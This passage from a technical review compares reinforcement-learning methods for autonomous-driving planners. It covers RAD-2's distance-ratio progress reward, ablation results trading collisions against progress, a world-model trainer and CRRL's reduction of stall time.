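The successor planner includes progress. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAD-2*, compare the distance the car covers with the distance the human driver covered in the same clip. If $\rho$ is the ratio of the two, the reward is

$$r = \min(\rho - 1.05,\, 0) + \min(1.10 - \rho,\, 0) + 1.$$

A car earns 1 point if it covers between 5% and 10% more distance than the human, 0.1 if it goes twice as far as the human, and −0.05 if it never moves. Because the human also waited at red lights, this reward does not penalise an ordinary wait, whereas a fixed penalty for every second of standing still would.

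In this system, a generator proposes several paths and a second network, the discriminator, scores them. Reinforcement trains the discriminator. The generator learns from corrected versions of its own paths, slower where a collision threatens and faster where the car lags behind without danger. The table gives collisions in 512 risky clips and the share of 512 other clips in which the car covered the full reference distance:

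| Training after initial imitation | Collided | Full distance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 51.6% |
| Generator, corrected paths | 28.7% | 39.1% |
| Generator, corrected paths and more imitation | 40.3% | 52.7% |
| Discriminator only | 33.7% | 72.8% |
| Both, with more imitation | 23.4% | 73.6% |

Correcting the generator alone made the car safer but slower, and further imitation restored its progress but increased collisions. Training both parts improved safety and progress together, so the trade-off that Zhou and colleagues found is not inevitable. Gao and colleagues do not count stalls either, and their correction for slow paths may not fix a complete stall. They describe it both as multiplying the distance travelled by a fixed factor, which leaves a distance of zero unchanged, and as adding a constant to the acceleration, which would get the car moving.

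Another recent system trains inside a world model, a network that predicts how the scene will change. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning in such a model lowered the collision rate and raised the completion rate across 1,000 test scenes.

*CRRL* (2026) directly measures how long a vehicle stays stalled. Its reinforcement training reduced this time by 31.8% at a roundabout and 51.8% at a T-junction. Off-road driving fell by 43.7% at the T-junction but did not fall at the roundabout. Moving a stalled vehicle with a recovery manoeuvre was not enough, because the policy from before this training then repeated the actions that had led to the stall, and the vehicle got stuck again.
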